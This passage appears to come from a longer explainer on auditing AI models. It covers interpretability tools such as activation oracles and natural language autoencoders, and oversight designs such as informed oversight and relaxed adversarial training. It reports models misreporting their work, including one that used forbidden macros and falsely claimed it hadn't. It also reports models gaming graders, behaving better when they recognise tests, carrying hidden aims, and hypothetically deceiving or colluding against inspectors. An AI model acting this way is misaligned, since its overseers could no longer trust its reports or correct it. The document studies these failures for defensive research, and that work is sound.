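Several tools exposed useful clues that the agent failed to use, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model wrote the expected test answers directly into its programs. Petri's summaries clearly described how another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

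The agent sometimes barely used a tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did, which helps explain why the technique worked much better when a helper model wrote the prompts. Other tools distracted the agent from better ideas. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only converse with the model, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

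A clue can also make an agent much more likely to find a behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. Using conversation alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight with the sparse autoencoder, which found features for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the techniques that used a helper model succeeded in 15, so the agent didn't need access to the model's internals to find this behaviour.

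For now, a tool's success in finding a relevant feature is weak evidence that an audit using the tool will reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable auditor might narrow the gap between the two.

### Asking questions about activations

Activation oracles make clues easier to use by putting them into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built them from copies of the models they wanted to examine. To use an oracle, a checker records activations while the student reads a prompt, then gives the oracle a question with placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder, a recorded activation v changes the oracle's own activation h to

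h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula scales v to the length of h, so activations from different sources have a similar influence. The oracle then answers the question in ordinary language.

The training used about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive, what instructions a model had received, and which words came just before or after the recorded activations. Although none of these activations came from a fine-tuned model, the oracles could still identify some things that models had learned in fine-tuning and that weren't in the prompt. When a model had learned to conceal a secret word, the oracles named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For hidden instructions that a model had received in code, the figures were 59% and 52%.

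An oracle that is right 21% of the time gives no sign of which answers are right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. When the auditor could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one improved accuracy for all four oracles and separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods did. The checker of the purchasing student has such a list (safe equipment, certificates or approval), but the oracle can't choose an aim that the checker has left off it.

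The wording of a question can change an oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes of wording raised or lowered scores by up to 10%, and one oracle gave a confident but made-up reason for a model's behaviour. An oracle can also fail to report something that an activation represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle finds no sign that the student is seeking approval, the checker should confirm that the oracle can detect this aim in a model known to have it before relying on the result.

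### Descriptions without a question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid leading questions with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, both scaled to length 1. A description therefore earns a better score if it helps the second model recover the activation. Before this training, both models learn from summaries of the text that the examined model was reading. In early experiments without this step, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

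The method has produced direct evidence about whether a model considers how it will be graded. In a training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its program claiming it hadn't. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it.

To test whether such descriptions capture something that affects behaviour, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at a single token. This made the model give odd numbers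 more often than adding a random direction did. The result is good evidence that the descriptions captured a cause of the behaviour, but the model had just read about the reward, and an aim learned over long training may be harder to find.

NLAs can also detect whether a model suspects a test, which matters for a student that seeks approval only when it expects a review. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those 10, the model never mentioned it. The researchers estimated a false alarm rate of about 4%, based on two of 50 ordinary coding sessions. They consider the measure useful for comparing situations but caution that it doesn't show how strongly a model suspects a test.

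They also returned to the model from the 2025 contest. Agents with an NLA could discover that the model was exploiting known biases in reward models, even without access to its training data. In a typical successful run, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions linking it to "known reward model biases". The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. Agents that could search only the early data, which contained the invented documents, usually found the answer quickly, and the NLA added nothing.

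To succeed, the NLA had to read a layer just before the middle of the model. One trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. The NLA also started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the invented study. Such an NLA may be repeating what it has already learned instead of describing the activation. Other researchers have found this problem in verbalisers.

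### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions contain many false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model answered questions about the original text using only the descriptions. Another checked each claim in the descriptions against the text.

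| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A description can be useful even when most of its claims are wrong. One NLA described a text that gave a singer's stage name and real name. The description contained several false names, but a reader could still tell that the text was about somebody's real name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

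More training doesn't solve the problem. In the Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, the rate of false claims stayed roughly level as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that false claims and writing defects increased. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which one NLA started from implausible descriptions and training did not correct this. Afterward, a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for an ordinary NLA.

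Lek and colleagues show why the reward can overlook a true statement. Because both activations have length 1, the lowest average error for a given description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average is zero, so the error is 2. A description that correctly rules out north and south leaves east and west, whose average is also zero, and earns nothing for being informative. The researchers' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the second model a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, knowing that north is impossible now helps. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims, but it can still reward them.

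The two halves of an NLA could also develop a private code, in which a false statement conveys accurate information about the activation to the second model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found such codes consistently in artificial tasks where the researchers knew the right answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in their NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction. But these tests could miss a code made of false claims, since a good paraphrase or translation preserves those claims.

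*Train the Model, Not the Reader* also proposes a remedy: training the examined model so that simple linear readouts can recover chosen information from its activations. In the artificial tasks, new NLAs then described that information faithfully and without the codes. A developer could try this during distillation, but would have to choose the information in advance. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead separates reading from answering. One model turns the activation into text, and a second, unchanged model answers questions from that text alone. A checker can then see whether an answer has any basis in the text.

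None of these error rates applies directly to claims about a student's aims. Lek and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the text the model had read didn't support it. A true claim such as "wants the officer's approval" would usually count as unsupported, because nothing in a bid shows what the student wants. A checker needs these claims most, since anyone can check the rest by reading the bid. If an NLA describes the purchasing student as considering what the officer will notice, the checker has a reason to produce a forgery that the officer would miss.

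## Having a stronger overseer inspect the student

Every tool described so far depends on the inspector using it well. On AuditBench, an AI agent often had a useful clue about a hidden behaviour but failed to follow it up, and a student more capable than its inspector could be even harder to check. Several years before AuditBench, Christiano and Hubinger had proposed having the amplified overseer, Amp(M), inspect the student. Amp(M) is the person H assisted by the model M. If H and M together can do more than M alone, they should also be better able to judge what M is doing. The texts proposing this contain arguments and designs but no experiments.

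### Informed oversight

In Christiano's example, a developer asks an agent for original art. An overseer who sees only the finished painting can't tell whether the agent invented it or copied an obscure work. If the agent looked at other pictures through an external memory, the overseer can read the record of what it looked at. If the agent memorised a painting in its weights, there is no such record, and the overseer needs a way to extract the information from the weights. Informed oversight is the problem of giving the overseer everything the agent knows about how good its action is.

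A more intelligent overseer can still have this problem, since even a brilliant critic hasn't seen every painting. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that oversees a weak agent A. A produces an action y, whose true value to B is U(y), and receives the reward B(y). The reward works as intended if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A can't predict B's errors. A's expected reward for each action then equals that action's expected true value, so maximising one maximises the other.

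Suppose the overseer values a fine original picture at 10, a modest original at 6 and a copy at −10. The agent hands in a skilful copy, and the overseer thinks it is 90% likely to be a fine original and 10% likely to be a copy. The reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. An honest attempt would have produced a modest original and received 6. The copy therefore receives 2 points more, although an overseer who knew what the agent knows would prefer the modest original by 16.

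The same difficulty arises when an agent defends a computer network. The overseer can see every bit the agent sends without knowing that one harmless-looking sequence lets an intruder in.

One commenter asked why the overseer couldn't simply reject any action it didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer who refused them all would hold the student back. Actions also don't divide neatly into those the overseer understands and those it doesn't, because every action has some consequences nobody has thought about. Asking the agent for an explanation may not help either, because the agent then earns its reward by being convincing.

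The overseer only has to understand the facts the student knows, not every step of its computation. Christiano compares this with linear regression, which finds coefficients that nobody could easily have chosen by hand but probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

Activation oracles are fairly close to what he had in mind, because they start as copies of the model they examine. But they usually failed to identify a model's secret word, so an overseer using one would still miss much of what its student has learned.

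### A toy model and a large fine

In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders designed a small version of the problem that researchers could build. The agent has to censor a dataset by removing one sensitive fact while changing the data as little as possible. For the purchasing records, that fact might be each firm's district.

1. The agent rewrites a batch of records.
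2. The overseer sees the rewritten records and the true districts for half of them, and tries to predict the districts for the other half.
3. The agent earns more reward the worse the overseer predicts.
4. The researchers also give the agent a hidden aim, which is to leave the district in the records in a form that its own decoder, a second network, can read.

The agent can use its decoder's gradients to improve the code, but it learns about the overseer only through the reward. Saunders expected the agent to find a code that was easy for its decoder to read but hard for the overseer, so the overseer would reward censorship that had failed.

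The decoder contains exactly the knowledge the overseer lacks, so Saunders has the agent hand over a copy with random noise added to the weights. The agent chooses how much noise to add. If it adds none, it is being fully honest, and the overseer can run the decoder and read off the districts. The proposal reports no results.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* starts from the assumption that the overseer will seldom catch the agent. It borrows a principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, that a punishment should be larger when it is less certain. If a forbidden action earns g when it goes unnoticed and the overseer detects it with probability p, the fine F has to satisfy

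(1 − p)g − pF < 0, or F > g(1 − p)/p

With g = 8 for the copied painting and a 1% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 792. In principle, even a very poor inspection tool could deter plagiarism if the fine were large enough.

The scheme is fragile in practice. If the tool wrongly flags one honest painting in a hundred, an honest agent loses about 7.9 points per painting to fines, which is more than a modest original earns. The tool must therefore be much more likely to flag copies than originals. An agent that learns by trial and error would also produce an average of about a hundred copies before its first fine, and training would reward nearly all of them.

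### Ascription universality

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define when an overseer knows at least as much as another computation, a property he calls ascription universality. He tries to do this without listing everything the computation knows and checking that the overseer knows it too, because nobody could do that for a student.

The definition requires a way to ascribe beliefs to each side. The overseer's beliefs are its answers to questions. Any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to the other computation, C, counts. An observer might assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out from its moves what it must believe about the position. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, an observer can say that it knows the number is prime. Different methods may ascribe different beliefs to C,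 and the overseer has to do better than all of them.

"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact moves some beliefs in the wrong direction. The definition instead takes the point of view of a third party, here called the judge, whose expectations are E. Let E₁ be the overseer's expectations and E₂ those ascribed to C. The overseer dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple statement Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

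E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Suppose X is 1 if a certificate is genuine and 0 if it isn't. The judge learns that the overseer gives the certificate a 30% chance of being genuine, while the student's behaviour implies 80%. If the overseer dominates the student, the judge's estimate should be 30%, because the overseer has already accounted for whatever led the student to 80%. If the judge settles on 50% instead, the judge suspects that the student noticed something the overseer missed.

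No fixed overseer can dominate every possible computation, so the definition lets the overseer grow with C. The overseer may also use C as a hint, for instance by reading a network's weights, activations and training data. One practical candidate is HCH, the tree of people consulting people, with interpretability tools that show what C is thinking and how this relates to its training data. According to the post, none of its practical candidates is plausibly universal without further ideas.

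A universal overseer would solve the problem of informed oversight. If the overseer gives action a₁ a higher score than a₂, it believes that a₁ is better. The judge trusts the overseer's beliefs over both the student's and their own, so the judge must agree. A student that picks the higher-scoring action therefore picks the one the judge would want. In the painting example, the overseer would have known that the painting was copied and scored it −10.

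The difficulty of domination depends on what the student does internally. If it applies rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", the overseer can follow the deductions, see that the rules predicted the training data well, and adopt them. Domination is harder if the student simulates a room atom by atom, because the simulation may imply a great deal about the people in the room, but the overseer has to discover which atoms make up each person. Interpretability researchers face a similar task when they try to connect activations with concepts. The worst case is a process that produces true statements to earn trust and exploit it later. Because its record supports believing it, the overseer would need to understand its internals to have a reason for doubt.

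Domination also depends on the judge's beliefs. The post gives the example of Google's engineers, who might believe that their AI serves a user well while the user, who has different beliefs, disagrees. Similarly, if a student plans to trick a universal overseer, the judge expects the plan to fail, but it might still succeed. The risk grows if a developer tries many students, because one may happen to fool the overseer. To address this, the overseer would have to dominate the whole search, including the final selection.

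### Intermittent oversight

Hubinger describes two ways to build inspection by the amplified overseer into the loop of amplification and distillation. In the simpler one, intermittent oversight, inspections take place between rounds:

1. M trains to imitate Amp(target), where the target is a saved version of M that stays fixed for the round.
2. Before the new M replaces the target, H inspects it with the help of a previous version of the model. H uses interpretability tools and searches for inputs that make M fail.
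3. If the inspection finds nothing deceptive or catastrophic, M becomes the new target and the next round begins. Otherwise, the developers fix the problem or try another approach.

This schedule ensures that the overseer is at least as strong as any target the student has imitated. But the student can become stronger than its target by compressing what the target does, so the overseer isn't guaranteed to be stronger than the student. Even a stronger overseer could fail if hiding a computation is easier than finding it.

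The inspections also have to be frequent, because a student that has begun to deceive its overseer may disguise the relevant computations before the next inspection. Hubinger suggests having the overseer check for myopia instead, since a myopic student would have no reason to deceive. The overseer might also reject every student, because ordinary training may not produce models transparent enough for it to clear.

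### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger's other design trains the student on the overseer's verdict, so inspection shapes the student throughout training. An adversary looks for failures. It can't construct some dangerous inputs in advance, such as one containing a digital signature that only its owner can produce, so Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a class of inputs instead. He calls such a description a pseudo-input.

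In Christiano's version, the rules have to limit which descriptions of inputs are allowed. "An input that contains X" is fair, because a good student can behave well on all such inputs. But no student could pass if the description were "inputs that would make the student want to kill everyone", which is unfair because it includes only inputs on which the student fails.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* replaces this restriction with a probability. Let x be an input that the student M meets in deployment, and let α be the adversary's description, with α(x) meaning that x fits it. The student's penalty is

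penalty = P(α(x)) × P(M(x) is unacceptable | α(x))

Amp(M) estimates both probabilities, and the adversary tries to find the description for which their product is highest. Unfair descriptions no longer need a special rule, because inputs that fit them will be very unlikely if the student is good.

Suppose the purchasing student accepts unsafe equipment whenever a bid carries a certain ministry's digital signature. The adversary can't forge the signature but can describe it. Amp(M) estimates that 0.2% of future bids will carry it and that the student will behave unacceptably on 90% of those. The penalty is 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018, or 1.8 unacceptable decisions per thousand bids.

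The product is the probability that a bid fits the description and the student fails on it, so it can't exceed the student's total failure rate. Suppose the student also fails on 1% of bids from the mayor's district, which make up 5% of the total, and none of these carry the signature. Describing the district alone would give a penalty of 0.0005. A description that covers both kinds of bid would give 0.0023, which is the total failure rate if the student has no other faults. The penalty equals the total failure rate only when some description covers every failure.

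The second factor is difficult to estimate because the overseer may not have any examples of inputs that fit the description. Assigning probabilities to logical statements, such as whether one number divides another, is also a technical problem. The post suggests asking Amp(M) for its break-even price on a contract that pays $1 if an input fits the description and the student misbehaves, and refunds the price if no input fits. A break-even price of 90 cents corresponds to a probability of 90%.

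The overseer only has to consider triggers that the student knows about and can test for, since no others can affect what the student does. Because Amp(M) has M's help, it should know about any trigger that M knows about. This is the same requirement as in informed oversight.

During training, the student minimises

loss = imitation loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Full inspections are likely to be very expensive, so Hubinger has suggested training a cheaper model to approximate the overseer's verdict between them.

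The overseer should start out suspicious. If parts of the student are opaque, the adversary can name any failure that the readable parts don't rule out, and the penalty stays high. The adversary only has to raise a reasonable doubt, so a bad student can't avoid the penalty unless it convinces the overseer that it is safe. A good student must also be able to remove that doubt, so the design works only if training can find a student that is competent, acceptable and transparent enough for Amp(M) to confirm this. The post regards this as the most critical of its conditions.

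One case it considers difficult is a student that has learned to predict the overseer's verdicts. Such a student could use the predictions to behave well, or to misbehave only when it expects the overseer not to object, as Student C does with its reviewer. The overseer would have to find every difference between its own standard and the student's copy of it. The student's whole training history would help, because the overseer could see how the copy developed.

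Intermittent oversight may have to uncover deception that is already established, whereas relaxed adversarial training can push the student away from deception before it starts. But relaxed adversarial training may also teach the student to pass the inspection without having the property it is meant to confirm. Hubinger has considered making the inspection a condition the student must meet, separate from the loss. He doubted that this would help much, because the student may have its own reasons to game the inspection and because transparency is hard enough to achieve that training should push strongly towards it.

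### Three routes to transparency

Both designs depend on the overseer being able to understand the student. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes three ways to achieve this:

- Inspection: the overseer applies interpretability tools to the trained student.
- Training: the developer rewards the student for being easy to understand.
- Architecture: the developer builds the network so that its parts have separate, known roles.

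According to the post, some combination will probably be necessary. If the most capable models turn out to work by searching for the best plan, a developer could give the purchasing student separate modules for its knowledge of firms and equipment, its search through the options, and its goal. Training would reward the student for keeping these functions separate, and the overseer would inspect the modules to confirm that no part of the goal had ended up in the other two. The overseer would then only have to check that the goal was right and that the other two modules favoured no particular goal.

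If capable models don't need to search in this way, a developer could train one only to predict, then inspect it to make sure it hadn't developed a goal or begun to search. A person would use the model's knowledge to make the decisions, but working this way, they might not keep up with other AI systems.

The goal module is appealing because it would show what goal the student is pursuing, which probes and activation oracles have struggled to do. But the maze network also tended to move towards the corner, and its researchers never found where in the network this tendency came from. An overseer that finds the right goal in the goal module therefore still has to show that nothing elsewhere in the student is acting as a second goal.

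### Checking a fast student against a slow model

Christiano also hoped to prove mathematically that a fast student never departs badly from a slow, trusted model of the overseer. The slow model would serve as the exact definition of acceptable behaviour. Developers can favour reliability over speed when building it, because nobody has to run it in everyday use.

Amplification could extend the method from round to round. If the developers have a trusted model of H, they can combine it with a trusted assistant to get a trusted model of Amp(M). They verify the next student against that model, and the student becomes the trusted assistant for the following round. The whole chain depends on the first model of H. Christiano suggested making that model easier to get by restricting it to a small range of questions, starting with weaker models, or replacing H with a simple set of explicit reasoning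 rules.

The main objection is that the verifier would have to query the slow model far more often than training does, and this problem gets worse as the environment becomes more complex. If training takes a million queries at one second each, it needs about 12 days of computing. Verification with a thousand times as many queries would need almost 32 years. Christiano hopes verification can take much less computing, but that depends on choosing a property that is easy to satisfy, such as one that even an untrained model has.

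A verifier also can't check the inputs one at a time, because even a form with 300 yes-or-no questions has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets of answers. Practical methods shorten the proof by letting the adversary use attacks that don't correspond to any real input. Suppose part of a student computes max(0, x) − max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1. The result is always zero, but a crude verifier that lets each term vary separately between 0 and 1 will report that it could be 1. If such a verifier finds no attack, none exists, but an attack it does find may not correspond to any real input.

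Christiano noticed that the same idea could work without an exact definition of acceptable behaviour. Developers could widen the range of attacks and have an overseer judge the results. Pseudo-inputs widen the range because a description of an input can succeed as an attack even if nobody knows an input that fits it. The result then depends on the overseer's estimates, so it no longer has the certainty of a proof.

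### When the overseer depends on the student

In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary, the overseer and the probability estimates all rely on M. If M is unacceptable, its help with the inspection may be unacceptable too. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes having an older, trusted version of the model help inspect the newer ones. Let n be the smallest number of training steps in which a student could go from being trustworthy to being able to fool its overseer. As long as inspections are fewer than n steps apart, the older version should still be able to recognise a fault. If it finds one, it can search the saved copies for the point where the fault first appeared, and the developers retrain from just before it. If each inspection halves the range, searching 1,000 copies takes only about 10 inspections. This shortcut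 works only if a fault stays visible once it has appeared. If a student starts hiding the fault at copy 600, an inspection of copy 800 finds nothing, and the search wrongly moves on to later copies.

At the start, no trusted older model exists, so H has to inspect simple models with interpretability tools alone. Later, the method relies on training being gradual. A commenter doubted that training would always be gradual, because a future method might predict where the student is heading and move it there directly. Hubinger said this would surprise him.

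Christiano relied on repeated inspections to make up for an imperfect overseer. If the amplified model fails at 10% of its inspection tasks, then 10% of the inspections are faulty, but this does not mean that the student is dangerous on 10% of its inputs. Developers can freeze a promising student and keep inspecting it for much longer. The commenter pointed out that a guarantee about average performance still allows a long run of errors, perhaps 1,000 in a row. Christiano replied that developers could inspect the student 1,001 times, which he expected to be a tiny part of the cost of training.

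Repetition helps much less if the inspections fail for a shared reason. Ten independent inspections that each miss a fault 10% of the time would all miss it once in ten billion cases. But if 4% of faults are of a kind that the overseer can't recognise, no number of inspections can bring the chance of missing a fault below 4%. The railway models have such a fault. M₁ leaves out tunnel maintenance, so it can't help H notice that M₂ does the same.

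Models could also turn against their overseer together. A reader of Hubinger's overview imagined a model that suddenly realises its goals differ from H's and decides to hide this. When H asks the previous version to examine it, that version may realise the same thing and make the same decision. Hubinger agreed that this would be a problem, and thought the earlier model was already unsafe because it cooperated only because it had not thought the matter through. The overseer would have to either detect that a model would become deceptive if it thought for longer, which he expected to be difficult, or confirm that the model was myopic.

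An inspector from another family of models, such as the Claude agent that examined Llama models in AuditBench, would be less likely to share the student's faults. But it wouldn't automatically have the student's knowledge, which is the main reason for using Amp(M). Tools that examine the student's internals are meant to make up for this, but their results on AuditBench were mixed. A developer could use both kinds of inspector and investigate any disagreement between them.

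A student can also mislead the overseer without trying to. Training favours whatever scores well, so if an unrelated line of thought happens to trigger a mistake in the overseer's evaluation that raises the student's score, training will strengthen that line of thought. An overseer looking for hostile plans wouldn't find any. Hubinger hoped that such a habit would develop slowly enough for regular inspections to catch it, and that an uncertain overseer would withhold approval. The commenter who raised the problem replied that training uses far more computing power than the student and could eventually find every such mistake.

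Christiano warns that repeated selection may leave only the failures the overseer can't understand, and this applies to both of Hubinger's designs. Relaxed adversarial training does more to prevent deception than intermittent oversight, but because it selects at every step rather than once per round, it also depends more heavily on the overseer's tools having no blind spots.

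## How much a passed check shows

Before relying on a tool, a checker can look for its blind spots by running it on students with known faults. For the purchasing task, a developer could train one student to ignore certificates, another to favour firms from the mayor's district and a third to seek the officer's approval. Somebody who doesn't know which student is which then runs the check. The check's detection rate is the share of faulty students this person identifies.

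The planted faults should be about as hard to find as real ones. Narrowly trained test models are easy to interpret, so the developer should mix the faulty examples into the same broad data that ordinary students learn from. The faults should also come from several training methods, since tools tested on AuditBench did much better on models trained with some methods than with others. Even then, the detection rate applies only to the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

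To count false alarms, the developer also needs students known to be faithful, which a small task can provide. If each case consists of 12 yes-or-no facts, there are only 4,096 possible cases, and the developer can run a separately trained student on all of them. A student that matches the overseer every time makes faithful decisions, even if it reaches them differently. Such a student is a better control than an exact copy of the overseer's network, which would make the test too easy. On larger tasks, nobody can be sure that a student is faithful, so some apparent false alarms may be real faults.

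These trials need many students. Suppose a check catches 7 of 10 planted faults. If every detection rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 39% and 89%.

When a check produces an explanation, the developer can test that too. Barez and colleagues propose five tests:

- whether a method's importance scores match the measured effects of changing the components
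- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- whether the result survives new random seeds, settings and wordings
- whether the components cause the behaviour
- whether people can use the explanation

For the fourth, they define

necessity = 1 − (score with the components disabled / normal score)

sufficiency = score with everything else disabled / normal score

Suppose a student chooses the right bid 96% of the time, 60% with its certificate components disabled, and 90% with everything else disabled. Sufficiency is then 0.94 and necessity only 0.375. But even reducing this student to guessing between two bids would give a necessity of just 0.48, because it would still be right half the time. The survey recommends repeating the test with random sets of the same number of components to show how much damage to expect by chance.

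The fifth test compares how well people predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation. A checker could adapt it to faithfulness by asking people to predict the bids on which the student and overseer will disagree. If the explanation doesn't improve their predictions, they have learned little about faithfulness from it, even if it sounds convincing.

### Comparing the check with cheaper ones

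Asking a student how it chooses between bids and searching its training data for mentions of the mayor's district are both quick checks. Both can miss a fault, especially one that the student conceals or acquired through subliminal learning. Barez and colleagues consider a model's account of itself useful for suggesting hypotheses, but not for showing that the model has no hidden aim.

An internal check still has to find something that these methods miss, which is hard. The survey cites evidence that prompting often controls a model's behaviour better than methods that change its internals, and a study in which tools such as activation oracles gave no clear advantage to AI agents investigating a model.

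An internal check's detection rate alone doesn't show how much the check adds to other tests. Suppose that out of 100 unfaithful students, asking exposes 60 and the internal check exposes 70. If 58 students are exposed by both, the internal check adds only 12. If only 40 are exposed by both, it adds 30. The developer should therefore measure how many unfaithful students the internal check exposes among those that have already passed the tests that take less work to run.

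### What a pass does to the odds

Suppose 10% of students are unfaithful, and a check catches 70% of them but also flags 10% of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 students, 100 are unfaithful and 900 are faithful. The check flags 70 unfaithful students and 90 faithful ones, so 30 unfaithful and 810 faithful students pass. A student that passes is therefore unfaithful with probability 30/840, or about 3.6%. A flagged student is unfaithful with probability 70/160, or about 44%, so more than half of the flagged students are faithful.

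The same calculation is simpler with odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

Here the multiplier is 0.3/0.9, so the first pass divides the odds by three, from 1:9 to 1:27. A second pass divides them by three again only if the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| Second check | Unfaithful students that pass | Faithful students that pass | Chance that a passing student is unfaithful |
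|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| Independent, with the same error rates | 9 | 729 | 1.2% |
| Flags exactly the same students | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| Misses the same unfaithful students but raises independent false alarms | 30 | 729 | 4.0% |

In the last row, the second check makes a pass slightly less reassuring because the only students it removes are faithful ones.

Real checks are seldom fully independent. Two tools may read the same layer, or two AI inspectors may have learned from similar data. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an outside critique of one of Anthropic's assessments, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

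The risk that remains after a pass also depends on how common unfaithful students are to begin with, which nobody knows. One pass lowers a 1% risk to about 0.3%, but a 50% risk only to 25%. The detection rate is uncertain too. If the 70% came from catching 7 of 10 planted faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 89%, which would put the risk after one pass anywhere from 7.0% down to 1.3%.

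Retraining flagged students can undo some of the check's benefit. If the developer instead discards them and trains replacements in the same way, the risk that a student that passes is unfaithful stays at 3.6%. Suppose the developer retrains all 160 flagged students until they pass, but for half of the 70 unfaithful ones this removes only the signs that the check detects. All 1,000 students then go into use, and 65 of them are unfaithful. The risk is now 6.5%, almost twice as high as when flagged students are discarded.

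### What a report of the check should contain

A reader can't do these calculations from the word "passed". For the purchasing student, a useful report would include:

- **The standard:** for example, agreement with what the officer would decide from the same documents, or the absence of catastrophic decisions.
- **The access:** whether the checker had the student's weights, its training data, its earlier versions and the overseer's internals, and whether anyone had already used the check during training.
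- **The error rates:** how many planted and faithful students the developer tried, how they were trained, and how many the check flagged in each group.
- **The coverage:** which layers, features and inputs the checker examined.
- **The gaps:** the kinds of failure that the developer never tried, such as a student that misbehaves only when it sees a particular digital signature.
- **The comparison:** what the cheaper methods found on the same students.

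Barez and colleagues want claims to be equally specific. For example, a checker should report finding no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of importance scores, rather than claim that none exists. In their survey, they give the hypothetical case of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computation. The circuit could be anywhere in the other 70%, and nobody can yet measure coverage exactly. They also ask researchers to publish unfavourable results and unexplained behaviour along with their successes.

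### Whether interpretability can certify a student

Researchers disagree about how much these gaps could shrink with better tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses a measurable task that stands in for a safety problem, tries the simplest methods first and judges every method by its results.

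The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about how the model worked.

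This is good evidence that partial understanding can expose a false pass. It is weaker evidence about the true rate of misbehaviour, because the intervention only partly suppressed the awareness and could have had side effects. The DeepMind team describes ruling out side effects as a core difficulty of such experiments.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also contributed to its change of direction. It spent much of 2024 on them and expected a probe built from a few readable features to generalise better to unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, and for Sonnet 4.5 they did no better than the simple direction. The team still considers them powerful for discovering things that nobody was looking for, including a hidden aim. This is the team's own summary of the evidence, but it goes against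 a method the team had invested heavily in.

A checker who suspects that the purchasing student favours one district should collect examples and train a simple probe. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when the checker has no particular suspicion. However, simple methods also have problems with unfamiliar data. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions found with one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, and that they fail without producing an error.

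In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao argues for the more demanding goal of fully understanding a model. He compares testing a model from outside to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones. If developers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to know when it will stop working.

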